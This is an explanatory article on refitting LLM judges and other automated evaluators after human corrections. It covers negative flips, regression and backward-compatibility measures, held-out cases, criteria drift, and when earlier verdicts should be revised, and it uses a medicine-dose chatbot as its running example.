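# Refitting automated evaluators: keeping earlier correct verdicts while learning from new corrections

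## What a fitted evaluation rule is and how it is refitted

An automated evaluator gives a verdict on an output, such as pass or fail on a chatbot's reply. Companies use evaluators because their staff cannot read everything their AI products write. Many evaluators are LLM judges, in which a large language model reads the output and some instructions, then returns a verdict, often with a reason. According to *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), judges that work from a rubric, a written set of criteria, now score a large share of open-ended model output, from summaries to medical conversations.

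When an evaluator makes a mistake, a person can overrule its verdict with a label, sometimes with a reason attached. This label is a correction. The evaluation rule is the part of the evaluator that a team can adjust in response. Once someone has adjusted the rule to agree with labelled cases, it is a fitted rule, and changing it again to agree with new corrections is a refit. A change broad enough to fix the corrected case often affects other cases, including some that the evaluator already had right.

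Automated evaluators can produce many doubtful verdicts. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the evaluators at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. Each evaluator looks for a single kind of failure, such as a false factual claim or excessive praise. Over six months, they made 2.5 million evaluations and failed 140,000 outputs. The team had a second model re-examine those failures, and it did not corroborate 94% of them. This suggests that many verdicts may need correcting, though the 94% is not an error rate, because a second model is no substitute for a human reviewer.

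### A refit that repairs one verdict and breaks another

Suppose the evaluator for a health-information chatbot has a short rule that fails any reply stating a medicine dose. A user asks how much of an over-the-counter painkiller an adult can take, and the chatbot quotes the dose printed on the label. The evaluator fails the reply. A pharmacist reviewing the verdict changes it to a pass and notes that anyone can read the dose on the box. The team then refits the rule to pass replies that give doses found on public labels.

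The refitted rule now gives the correct verdict on the pharmacist's case. A week earlier, a parent had asked about a small child with a fever, and the chatbot had answered with the adult dose from the same label. The old rule correctly failed that reply, but the refitted rule passes it.

| Reply | Right verdict | Current rule | Candidate rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes the label dose to an adult | pass | fail | pass |
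| Gives the adult label dose for a small child | fail | fail | pass |
| States a dose that appears on no label | fail | fail | fail |
| Describes the medicine and states no dose | pass | pass | pass |

The current rule is the one in use, and the candidate rule is the refitted one the team proposes to replace it with. Both get three of the four replies right. The current rule has no condition about children, and it fails the dangerous reply only because it fails every reply that gives a dose.

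### The forms an evaluation rule takes

The team could have written its dose rule as a coded condition, a small program that searches each reply for a number followed by "mg" or "ml". Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends such checks wherever they are sufficient, because they are fast, cheap, reproducible and easy to debug. But they reject valid outputs that don't match the expected pattern. Anthropic gives the example of CORE-Bench, a benchmark on which its model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42%. A researcher found that one check rejected "96.12" because it required "96.124991…", that some tasks were ambiguous, and that others could not be reproduced exactly. After repairs and with a less restrictive test set-up, the model scored 95%, but Anthropic does not say how much of the gain came from fixing the checks. The dose program would also make the opposite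 error, because it would miss a dose written as "take two tablets".

An LLM judge's rule is usually text. MagicSchool's rubrics define a failure and give examples of it, and the team did much of its refitting by adding or substituting standard blocks of wording. One block instructs the judge to pass the output if the violation is a judgment call. Another requires the failure to dominate the response, so a single local instance is not enough. Such edits are quick to make and easy to read, but the model reads the whole rubric on every case, including sentences added for only one kind of reply.

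Examples can express part of an evaluation rule. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a practitioner's guide, reproduces a judge prompt for Honeycomb, whose Query Assistant turns plain-English requests into data queries. The prompt contains a description of the query language, some guidelines, and past queries with an expert's critique and verdict on each. In one example, the user wants the slowest trace (the record of one request through a system). The expert marks the query bad because it plots the maximum duration over time without grouping by trace, so the user can't tell which trace was slowest. The expert doesn't need to turn this critique into a general guideline, but the model then has to infer which other queries it applies to, because the exact boundary of the rule is not written down.

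Honeycomb's examples were fixed, but other judges retrieve theirs from a memory. The system in Databricks' *MemAlign* gives the model all the stored guidelines and the past examples most relevant to the case, so the prompt may differ from one reply to the next.

Finally, the rule can be stored in trained weights. In *VERA*, Xu, Razak and colleagues (2026) train judges of 8 and 14 billion parameters and update them in rounds as newly verified verdicts arrive. A team can't read a dose exception from the weights, so it has to run the judge on cases to find out how an update changed the verdicts.

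Verdicts can change without a refit. At MagicSchool, a vendor upgraded the model that one evaluator ran on, and the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day. The team had to investigate to confirm that the product was no worse and only the measurement had changed. A record of earlier correct verdicts therefore applies to one rule on one model version, and it needs to be labeled with both for later comparisons.

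### The refit cycle

A refit has four steps. The evaluator gives verdicts, a person corrects some of them, a person or program changes the rule, and the team deploys the changed rule.

At Honeycomb, people did all of this by hand. The consultant who built the judge sent a spreadsheet of requests, queries, critiques and verdicts to the company's expert, Phillip Carter, who filled in his own version. The consultant then revised the prompt and sent the next batch. After three rounds, the judge and Carter agreed more than 90% of the time. Raw agreement was a fair measure because about half the queries were bad. If only 2% had been bad, a judge that passed everything would have agreed with Carter 98% of the time. While reading the judge's critiques, Carter also found that he had been inconsistent on some edge cases, so his standard was changing a little along with the rule. This is an instance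 of criteria drift, in which people's standards change as they see and grade more outputs.

Commercial tools shorten the cycle. In LangSmith, a platform for testing applications built on language models, the prompt of an LLM judge can contain a placeholder for examples. A reviewer who disagrees with a score can correct it and attach an explanation, which LangSmith also inserts into the prompt, according to LangChain's *How to audit evaluator scores*. LangChain's *How to improve your evaluator with few-shot examples* describes how the software automatically stores the case, the corrected score and the explanation in a dataset, and how later runs of the evaluator draw their examples from it. A correction may take a minute or two to reach the dataset.

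In this design, adding a correction refits the judge. LangChain's instructions include no step for rerunning the new prompt on earlier cases before adopting it. The pharmacist's note about the label would go into the judge's prompt and be there for the next question about a child's fever.

By default the prompt includes five examples, and if the dataset holds more, the software picks five at random. If the dataset holds twenty corrections and each is equally likely to be picked, any one of them has a one-in-four chance of being in the prompt. So a correction that worked last month may be absent today, and the verdict it fixed may be wrong again.

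Databricks' *Align LLM judges with human feedback* keeps the candidate separate for longer. Experts review the judge's assessments, a function called `align()` builds a new judge from the disagreements, and the user registers that judge for production, preferably under a new name. MLflow's *Judge Alignment*, which documents the underlying open-source software, explains that the method needs cases with both a judge's verdict and a human one. The minimum is ten such cases, and Databricks expects better results with 50 to 100.

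Databricks also supplies a sample function for checking the new judge, although its instructions put this check after the code that registers the judge. The function calculates how often the old and new judges each agree with the human label, and returns the two accuracies and the difference. For the four dose replies, it would return 75%, 75% and an improvement of zero, which would not show that the new judge had corrected one verdict and got another wrong that the old judge had right (a negative flip).

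The advertised gains also don't show how many earlier correct verdicts an average refit loses. Databricks promises 30 to 50 percent better agreement with people, while MLflow gives the same range for the reduction in false positives and negatives. These are different quantities. A judge that agrees with people 80% of the time can't improve its agreement by 30 percent, but it could well make 30 percent fewer errors. Neither figure comes with an experiment.

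### Fitting, selection and held-out cases

The sample function lets a user test the new judge on the same cases used to build it. The judge would score well, but the score would be poor evidence of how it handles new cases. If the prompt includes the pharmacist's corrected reply with its verdict, passing the identical reply shows only that the judge can copy that verdict. Teams therefore use separate labelled cases for building and testing.

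Fitting cases shape the rule, either as corrections that someone reads before rewriting the rubric, as examples in the prompt, or as training data for the weights. Selection cases help the team choose between candidate rules. The team scores several wordings on the same labelled cases and keeps the best. The held-out set contains labelled cases used for neither fitting nor selection, and the team uses it to estimate how accurate the finished rule will be on unlabelled cases.

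Selection cases can't supply that final estimate, even though the judge never saw their answers, because the rule that scores best on them may owe part of its score to luck. Suppose ten candidate rules would each be right on 80% of all cases, and the team scores them on 50. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or about 6 percentage points. If the ten rules make their mistakes independently, the best of them will score around 88% on average, which overstates its accuracy by about eight points. Ten wordings of one rubric share many of their mistakes, so the real overstatement is smaller, but the best score is still too high on average. The same thing happens with a held-out set if the team looks at the result, revises the rule and tests again on the same cases, because it is then using those cases for selection.

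Fitting an LLM judge takes a much smaller share of the labelled data than training usually does in machine learning, because a prompt has room for few examples. *AI Evals*, a guide that grew out of courses for more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, recommends labelling 100 to 200 cases for each kind of failure, then using 10 to 20 percent of them for fitting, 40 to 45 percent for refining the judge, and the rest for one final test. It also recommends having 30 to 50 passes and as many fails in each of the two larger groups, where possible. These numbers are rules of thumb from practice, and the guide presents its advice as opinion.

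MagicSchool used the same cases to select evaluators and to estimate their performance. The team wrote 570 synthetic severe failures and allowed evaluators in its most critical category into production only if they caught every failure written for them. It then reports that all 21 evaluators catch 100% of this set. The critical evaluators' reported score could not have been lower, because they needed a perfect score to enter production. The result is good evidence that the softer rubrics still catch those particular cases, but much weaker evidence about severe failures the team did not think to write.

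### Keeping old verdicts and judging new cases

Every refit therefore raises two questions: did it keep what was right, and will it be right on cases nobody has labelled?

An accuracy figure obscures the answer to the first question even when it comes from properly separated cases. In an experiment from *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), a judge used a ten-item checklist to decide whether responses were faithful to their source documents. A rewrite based on human labels changed all ten items. On separate evaluation cases, the share of faithful responses that the judge passed rose from 42.9% to 71.4%, while the share of unfaithful ones that it caught fell from 91.1% to 89.3%. The rise is the net result of 18 faithful responses that the judge newly passed and 2 that it used to pass but now failed, and only a case-by-case comparison reveals those 2.

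Xu and colleagues studied both questions using a judge with trained weights, on a confidential auditing task with two verdicts, critical and non-critical. They updated the judge with four batches of feedback and tested it on two sets of cases. They used the first set, 2,634 earlier cases, to check whether the judge still did well on old work. The second set held 894 cases from a later period, in which the proportion of critical cases had changed substantially. Both sets are necessary because a good result on one is little evidence of a good result on the other.

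With the dose rule, for example, the team could have satisfied the pharmacist by adding an exception for that one reply's exact wording. That refit would keep all the earlier correct verdicts, but the rule would wrongly fail the next reply that quotes a label correctly. The exception for all public labels passes that next reply, but it also passes the reply that gives the adult dose for the child.

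## Measuring what an update breaks

The refitted dose rule gained one correct verdict and lost another, which its unchanged accuracy concealed. Suppose a team compares a current rule and a candidate rule case by case on 1,000 labelled cases and gets these results:

| | Candidate rule right | Candidate rule wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Current rule right | 800 (still right) | 50 (negative flips) |
| Current rule wrong | 70 (positive flips) | 80 (still wrong) |

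The update fixed 70 verdicts and broke 50. The current rule is right on 800 + 50 = 850 cases, and the candidate on 800 + 70 = 870. Subtracting the first total from the second removes the 800 cases that both rules get right, which leaves:

change in accuracy = positive flip rate − negative flip rate

Both rates are shares of all 1,000 cases, so the gain is 7% − 5%, or 2 points. A candidate would also gain 2 points if it fixed 20 cases and broke none, or if it fixed all 150 of the current rule's errors and broke 130 other cases.

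If an evaluator has only two possible verdicts, every changed verdict either corrects an error or introduces one (a negative flip). A team can therefore run the old and new rules on unlabelled outputs and count the changed verdicts to get an upper limit on negative flips. In the example, this limit is 120.

### Five rates from the same four numbers

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
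| Negative flip rate | negative flips ÷ all cases | 50 / 1,000 = 5.0% |
| Regression rate | negative flips ÷ cases the current rule got right | 50 / 850 = 5.9% |
| Negative flip impact | negative flips ÷ the candidate's errors | 50 / 130 = 38.5% |
| Backward trust compatibility | still right ÷ cases the current rule got right | 800 / 850 = 94.1% |
| Backward error compatibility | still wrong ÷ the candidate's errors | 80 / 130 = 61.5% |

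Trust compatibility is 100% minus the regression rate, and error compatibility is 100% minus the negative flip impact, so two of the five measures are redundant.

The negative flip rate, which Yan, Xiong and colleagues introduced in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), can be low just because the current rule had few correct verdicts to lose. If a rule is right on 5% of cases and an update breaks all of them, the negative flip rate is 5%, the same as in the example, but the regression rate is 100%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) uses "negative flip rate" for the share of previously correct cases that become wrong, which is the regression rate here, so it is worth checking the denominator before comparing two published figures.

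The regression rate doesn't show how many of the remaining errors are new, so Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, recommend measuring error compatibility alongside trust compatibility. An almost perfect new model makes few errors, so its trust compatibility will be high even if all of those errors are new to its users.

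Error compatibility and negative flip impact have the opposite weakness, because they get worse when a candidate fixes more old errors. Suppose a second candidate breaks the same 50 cases but fixes 120. It is right on 920 cases and is the better rule. Yet its negative flip impact is 62.5%, because 50 of its 80 errors are new.

Cai, Mansimov and colleagues (2022) introduced negative flip impact in *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP*. They tested parsers, which work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Replacing one parser with another that differed only in its random seed gave a negative flip rate of 3.67% for whole sentences and 1.55% for single words. Negative flip impact was higher for words (19%) than for sentences (10%), because a parser gets far fewer words wrong than sentences. Flips in an LLM judge that marks a ten-item checklist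 before giving an overall verdict can likewise be counted by item or by overall verdict, and a team should report which it used.

The five rates don't show whether 50 negative flips is a lot for rules this accurate. Yan and colleagues compare the count with the number expected if the two rules' errors were independent. In that case, the candidate would be wrong on 13% of the 850 cases the current rule got right, or about 110. The actual 50 flips are 45% of that.

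### People and software that depend on the old behaviour

Trust compatibility began as a way to study people who work with an AI system and learn where they can rely on it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose system predicts with 95% accuracy whether a patient will be readmitted to hospital. After a year she knows she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a system that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients, and she still trusts it on them.

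They tested the effect with a game. Paid online workers decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents, and paying for a guaranteed correct answer earned nothing overall. Always accepting Marvin's advice also earned nothing on average, so workers could make money only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

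After 75 of the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. Workers scored better if the update introduced no new errors. If it did, they scored lower than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn a new pattern of mistakes. The game was deliberately harsh, since nobody could judge the objects by looking at them. A pharmacist who spot-checks an LLM judge can read the replies herself, but if she chooses which ones to check based on the judge's past mistakes, an update could mislead her in the same way.

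Bansal and colleagues also measured how many correct predictions survive ordinary retraining. They trained one classifier on 200 examples and a second on 5,000 for each of three tasks: predicting reoffending, death in hospital and credit default. The second classifier always performed better overall, but it kept only 40% to 76% of the first one's correct predictions, depending on the task and the type of classifier. The losses may be unusually large because the first classifiers had so little data that some of their correct answers were probably luck.

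Software can also depend on a model's old behaviour. Srivastava and colleagues simulated a fraud check that reads company names on receipts and looks them up in a list of fakes such as "Nlke". They retrained the character-recognition model on five times as much data, but with a quarter of the labels swapped between characters that people often confuse, such as the letter "o" and the digit "0". Accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, with a trust compatibility of 89% and an error compatibility of 71%. However, the broken cases were concentrated on the characters that the fraud check needed. The model's accuracy on the digit 0 fell from 89% to 10%, and the estimated chance of misreading "Nlke" rose from 55% to 86%.

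Breaking accuracy down by category doesn't always reveal such a concentration. In another of their experiments, a classifier sorted film reviews into positive and negative, and the new training data contained mislabelled reviews of comedies. At some levels of mislabelling, accuracy rose for both positive and negative reviews but fell for comedies. At one such level, comedies made up 59.5% of the negative flips. Someone has to read the flipped cases to find this pattern, but they don't need to suspect comedies in advance.

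If both accuracies are known, either compatibility score can be calculated from the other, so published figures can be checked. The character-recognition scores agree to within two points, but another pair in the paper does not. For two simple classifiers trained on the same data, both about 70.5% accurate, the paper gives a trust compatibility of 94.5% and an error compatibility of 78.3%. By the paper's formulas, a trust compatibility of 94.5% implies an error compatibility of about 87%, so at least one of the published numbers is probably wrong.

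### How often updates break correct answers

Yan and colleagues counted flips in image classifiers before developing a training method meant to reduce them. Two copies of one network, trained from different random starting points, were both 78.3% accurate on a standard photograph test but gave different labels to 10.4% of the images. Because the copies were equally accurate, replacing one with the other would turn as many correct labels wrong as wrong labels correct. If the copies never gave two different wrong labels to the same image, the replacement would therefore lose the correct label on about 5.2% of the images.

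Every update misclassified some images that the old network had classified correctly (negative flips), but larger improvements in accuracy came with fewer of them. Retraining a small network without changing its design left the error rate at 30%, and 6.44% of images were negative flips. Moving to a larger network cut the error rate to 26%, with 4.89% negative flips, and a third design cut it to 23%, with 4.03%.

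The same thing happens in text classification. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) replaced BERT-base, a language model they had trained for seven classification tasks, with the larger BERT-large. On a task with 40,000 test cases, accuracy rose by 0.35 points, but 2.82% of the cases were negative flips. The larger model must therefore have fixed about 3.2% of the cases, and its new errors offset about eight-ninths of those fixes.

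Across the seven tasks, the same replacement broke between 1.72% and 12.27% of cases. The highest figure is less certain than the rest because it comes from a task with only about 300 test cases. According to the paper's text, changing only the random seed could break at most 3.56% of cases, but the paper's results include 4.17% on one task and 11.43% on another, both with a few hundred test cases.

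Cai and colleagues found that moving a voice assistant's request parser to a larger language model improved accuracy by 0.77 points but broke 2.61% of the parser's smaller units of output. Those breakages made up 29% of the new parser's errors.

### Small gains and frequent flips

In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) extended the measurements to large language models. Companies often train a small add-on, called an adapter, to suit such a model to a particular task, and they have to retrain it when the underlying model changes. The team retrained adapters for four model updates across several tasks, using the same training method each time. The table gives four of the results on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracies and negative flip rates.

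| Update | Task | Accuracy | Negative flip rate | Regression rate | Negative flip impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | HellaSwag | 72.7% → 72.9% | 10.3% | 14.1% | 37.9% |
| Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 | HellaSwag | 32.4% → 69.8% | 2.5% | 7.6% | 8.2% |
| Vicuna 1.3 to Vicuna 1.5 | GSM8K | 26.7% → 29.9% | 11.6% | 43.4% | 16.6% |
| Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 | GSM8K | 3.4% → 30.0% | 2.0% | 58.9% | 2.9% |

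Echterhoff and colleagues conclude that negative flips are more frequent when an update improves accuracy less. The two HellaSwag rows fit this on every measure. Llama 2 was barely more accurate than Llama 1, yet one case in ten went from correct to incorrect.

On GSM8K, the conclusion depends on whether losses are measured against all problems or only those the old model had solved. The Phi update gained 27 points and had the lowest negative flip rate of the four updates, but it also had the highest regression rate, losing 59% of the problems that Phi 1 had solved. Phi 1 had solved so few problems that these losses were a small share of all cases. Even the negative flip rates include an exception on PIQA, a test of everyday reasoning, where an update that gained 16 points broke 7.8% of cases and one that gained 4 points broke 6.2%. With only four pairs of models, the finding is little more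 than a tendency.

In *MUSCLE*, negative flip rates were highest for the updates that changed overall accuracy least. If this also holds for evaluators, refits prompted by a handful of corrections would tend to have high negative flip rates, because they usually change overall accuracy very little. But every update in *MUSCLE* replaced the whole model, while a refit may add one sentence to a rubric, so its effect on other verdicts could be much smaller.

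### Unequal flips and graded verdicts

All of these rates count every broken verdict equally, and no more heavily than a missed fix. In the 1,000-case example, the candidate fixes 70 verdicts and breaks 50. The update is a net loss, despite its higher accuracy, if each broken verdict does more than 1.4 times as much harm as each fixed verdict does good. A team might well set the ratio above 1.4 when a broken verdict means the evaluator approves an adult dose for a child.

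Träuble, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates*, built such a ratio into a method for updating stored image labels when nobody knows the true ones. The method estimates how likely the old and new labels are to be right, and replaces the old label only if the new one is more likely by a factor larger than the ratio. If a negative flip is considered ten times as bad as a positive flip is good, the new label has to be more than ten times as likely to be right.

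Measures based on the two-by-two table of right and wrong verdicts before and after an update treat a change from one wrong label to another as harmless. Echterhoff and colleagues argue that people learn to work around a system's familiar mistakes, so they propose a rate that also counts changes between wrong answers. A pass/fail evaluator can't make such a change, because each case has only one possible wrong verdict, but a judge that scores replies from 1 to 5 can. If an expert would give a reply 3 and the judge moves from 2 to 5, the table counts the case as "still wrong" even though the error has doubled.

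With finer scores, it is also hard to decide how large a drop should count as a flip. Echterhoff and colleagues scored summaries by their word overlap with a reference summary. The update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 raised the average score from 32.06 to 32.28, but 49% of the summaries scored lower. That figure includes every drop, however small, so the team also reports changes in the average size of the gains and losses.

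### Measurements on LLM judges

Few published measurements cover a judge whose rule has been refitted. One is for the rewritten faithfulness checklist in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*. The reported percentages imply that the original checklist passed 24 faithful responses. The rewrite failed 2 of these, a regression rate of 8.3%. It failed 16 faithful responses in total, but the original had also failed the other 14. With numbers this small, one more regression would raise the rate by about 4 points.

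Larger counts exist for judges whose rule stayed the same while something else in the prompt changed. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) asked judges how two sentences relate, for instance whether the second follows from the first, and measured how their answers changed when the same items were presented differently. On one dataset, 1,524 answers changed, of which 701 went from correct to wrong and about 699 from wrong to correct. On another, 549 went from correct to wrong and about 525 from wrong to correct. Accuracy hardly moved on either dataset because these changes nearly cancelled out.

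Some verdicts would change even if the cases were presented in the same way. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a judge built on GPT-4o-mini had flip rates of up to 46% on individual questions.

It isn't clear whether correct or incorrect verdicts are more likely to change. In the study of 32 judges, the share of changed verdicts that were originally wrong was 1.6 to 5.4 times the overall error rate, depending on the dataset. This would make sense if judges are less sure of the answers they get wrong. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found the reverse in an experiment with altered prompts. After adjustment for how confident the judge had been, originally correct verdicts had 1.54 times the odds of flipping that incorrect ones had. Even a confident, correct verdict may therefore need rechecking after a change to the prompt.

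## When an earlier verdict ought to change

Counting negative flips requires a correct label for every case, but a label records one person's decision under the standard at the time. When a candidate rule changes an earlier verdict, the change is a revision if people now want a different verdict, and a regression only if they still want the old one.

It can be hard to tell whether a correction fixes a rule that never matched the company's policy or changes the policy itself. The pharmacist may have been doing either when she passed the reply that quoted the dose on the box. If she was changing the policy, the evaluator was right at the time to fail similar replies.

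### Four changed verdicts about medicine doses

Suppose the company decides in March that any reply giving a dose must also give the daily maximum. In January a reviewer passed a reply that left the maximum out, and the candidate rule now fails it. This is a negative flip against the January label, but it is not a regression, because the company wants the new verdict. The current rule hasn't changed, but it still passes the reply, which is now the wrong verdict. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, call this judge drift, in which a fixed judge agrees less with the policy people want it to apply because the users, the cases or the policy have changed. The new standard justifies only flips on replies that give a dose without the daily maximum, so if the candidate also starts failing replies that mention no dose, those flips are regressions.

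An old label can also be a plain mistake. Suppose a reviewer misread the strength of a children's syrup and passed a reply that gave twice the safe dose. A candidate that fails the reply has not regressed. But this label was already wrong in January, so any accuracy figure that relied on it was wrong too. The company's decision in March, by contrast, does not make the January figures wrong. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) allows for such mistakes by treating each recorded answer in MedCalc-Bench as an estimate of what a conscientious physician would answer. MedCalc-Bench is a set of medical calculation questions whose reference answers came from two language models and some scripts.

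Mistakes and changes of standard are easy to confuse. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) describes an audit that fixed more than 20 errors in the benchmark's calculators. Its list of logic and formula errors includes a unit conversion that multiplied where it should have divided, which was always wrong. It also includes a liver-disease score that the auditors updated to a newer version, but a doctor who used the older score before the new one came out was not making a mistake. A third entry changes the conversion factor for fentanyl patches from 0.13 to 2.4, citing 2022 guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and could be either a correction or an update. Finding out which past results were wrong at the time requires investigating each entry.

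The reply that gave an adult dose for a small child is different, because the current rule was right to fail it but did so for a bad reason, which is that it fails every reply that states a dose. The candidate's pass is still a regression, since everyone still wants the reply to fail. But going back to the current rule would bring back its wrong verdict on the adult's question, while adding a condition about the patient's age would get both right. The current rule's verdict was also poor evidence about similar cases. The rule would probably pass a reply telling the parent to give the child half of whatever they take themselves, because that reply states no dose.

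Finally, reviewers may disagree. Suppose an adult who has drunk two glasses of wine asks about a painkiller, and the chatbot quotes the label dose without mentioning alcohol. If 60% of pharmacists would pass this reply and the team labels it by the majority vote of three, two separate panels would reach opposite labels about 46% of the time. The team can classify a changed verdict on this case as a regression or a revision only after deciding how it wants such replies judged.

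Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, separate three reasons why human ratings vary. People interpret the task differently, their attention lapses, and some find both answers reasonable but have to pick one. Letting raters select every answer they find reasonable removes the forced choice. The team can then set a cut-off, such as failing a reply if at least 30% of pharmacists consider a fail reasonable. That settles the label for the alcohol case, so a change away from it would be a regression. When Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments, they found that using the usual one label per comment led them to select a judge that performed 34% worse than the one they selected with their approach.

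### Criteria drift

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) coined the term "criteria drift" for standards that change during grading. They did so after watching nine practitioners with experience building software on language models use EvalGen, the team's tool for building evaluators. The practitioners worked with 100 outputs from a program that chose up to three well-known people or things from a tweet and described each in a sentence.

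EvalGen suggested criteria, which the participants edited. While they graded outputs as good or bad, the tool wrote several checks for each criterion, as code or as judge prompts, and then kept the one that best matched the grades. Seven participants started from criteria, and two chose to grade some outputs first. All participants had up to 40 minutes.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they met new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them began by failing any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. An output with two proper nouns and one ordinary noun would have changed from bad to good. Several participants realised they needed to go back and change earlier grades, and were glad that EvalGen let them. Grading first didn't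 prevent this, because participants who did so also kept refining their criteria.

One participant did the opposite, and twice gave a bad grade to an output they thought was fine, to match their earlier grades. This kept the labels consistent, but an evaluator fitted to those labels would apply a standard the participant no longer held.

The sessions also produced a real example of a right verdict with a wrong reason. One participant wanted anything that appeared as a hashtag left out of the list, while another only wanted the "#" symbol removed. EvalGen gave both the same code, which searched for the symbol. For the first participant, the code correctly failed an output listing "#Nike", but it would have wrongly passed one listing "Nike" from the same hashtag.

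Some of these changes of mind may not be improvements. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) ask whether apparent drift is partly overfitting, in which people shape their criteria around the outputs they happened to see. They had five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, ten lay users and five language models write criteria from a task description, then revise them after reading three outputs. The dietitians and teachers wrote no criteria about visual formatting before reading the outputs, but afterwards the dietitians wrote 1.4 on average and the teachers 1.8. The groups' criteria also became more alike, often because they described features the outputs already had.

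A criterion prompted by one output can still be good. One dietitian banned the paleo diet after an output recommended it to someone trying to lose weight, and her ban would catch the same advice in any later output. A team could test for overfitting by applying the revised criteria to outputs from a different model and asking the experts whether they agree with the verdicts. Szymanski and colleagues did not run this test. They also asked participants to refine or add criteria after reading, so the request probably produced some of the additions. It remains unclear how much of criteria drift is overfitting.

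### An evaluator fitted to last month's ratings

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, measured what can happen when a team fits an evaluator to ratings collected at one time. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven research ideas from 0 to 10, then to rate a second set of seven, typically about three weeks later. Six ideas in each set came from an AI system. The seventh was a control from a published paper and was the same both times, though participants didn't know that an idea would be repeated.

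Between rounds, the team fitted an LLM-based evaluator to the first ratings and used it to choose the AI ideas for the second round. On first-round ideas held out of the fitting, its prediction error was 1.86, against 15.35 for an evaluator that weighted all eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, equally. A weak baseline may explain part of that gap. The qualities have scales of three or four points and the overall rating goes up to ten, so a plain average would be far too low unless someone rescaled it. The team also appears to have used the held-out ideas to tune one of the evaluator's settings, which would make them selection cases.

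The AI ideas in the second round scored 0.29 points higher than those in the first, which looks like a success for the fitted evaluator. But the control idea rose by 0.44 points, and nobody had changed a word of it. That rise must have come from the raters. If they had become equally generous towards the AI ideas, those would have gained 0.44 points without being any better. The team therefore calculated, for each person:

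corrected gain = change in AI ideas' ratings − change in control idea's rating

If someone's average rating of the AI ideas rose from 5 to 5.5 and their rating of the control rose from 6 to 7, their corrected gain is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Across all 63 people, the average corrected gain was about 0.29 − 0.44 = −0.15, so correcting for the control removed the gain.

However, the evidence that standards rose is weak. The 95% confidence interval for the control's rise runs from −0.12 to 1.01, which includes zero. The interval for the corrected gain runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so the true gain could be larger than the original 0.29. Each person rated only one control, and individual ratings were so unstable that a change in a single rating would have to exceed 4.4 points to be clearly real. In a separate group of 24 people who rated the same seven ideas twice, scores rose by only 0.13 points, which could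 also be chance. The study is stronger evidence that an apparent gain needs to be checked against an unchanged control than that researchers' standards drift upwards.

Zhang and colleagues also found no significant change in how much weight people gave to each quality. If people's standards did change, they probably graded slightly more generously but still valued the same qualities. In a pass/fail evaluator, that shift would mostly affect borderline cases. The pharmacist could check for it by regrading a few unchanged replies in each round of corrections.

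### Whether past verdicts should bind

One argument for treating past verdicts as binding is that they let a company compare pass rates over time. If similar replies get different verdicts this month than they did last month, the company can't tell whether its chatbot improved. But it can also get a fair comparison by regrading last month's replies under the new standard, if it can afford the labels.

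The next premise is that a reviewer who disagrees with an old verdict is no more likely to be right than the reviewer who gave it. The unstable ratings at Duke support this for second reviews of the same material, but the premise fails when the later reviewer knows something the earlier one didn't, such as the true strength of the syrup.

The argument's last premise is that a team free to relabel cases whenever it likes can rescue any candidate by declaring each negative flip a revision. This is the strongest of the three premises, but it supports controls on relabelling rather than a ban. For example, the team could have someone choose the label without seeing either rule's verdict, since the verdicts might influence them.

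The argument for revising past verdicts is that an evaluator is meant to apply the standard people hold now. Few would dispute this after a deliberate change of policy. The argument is less clear for criteria drift, because people's current standard may depend on the last twenty outputs they read.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that people can't fully state their standards before seeing outputs, based on nine people working briefly on a task that most of them had not chosen. Szymanski and colleagues studied dietitians who wrote detailed criteria in advance, including numerical limits on sugar, but they too added more after reading outputs. So people can state a good part of their standards beforehand, though probably not all.

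This doesn't show that later verdicts reflect a better-developed standard and should override earlier ones whenever they conflict. The two participants who relaxed their proper-noun criterion may have realised that it was too strict, or they may have lowered it to suit a model that kept failing it. Whether the original criterion was too strict depends on what the list of names is for, and grading more outputs won't settle that.

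The first argument is a convincing objection to revising verdicts for convenience, and the second to never revising them. An old verdict should therefore stand until someone gives a reason to change it that would apply equally to other cases, much as courts are expected to explain why they depart from precedent.

### Recording a revision

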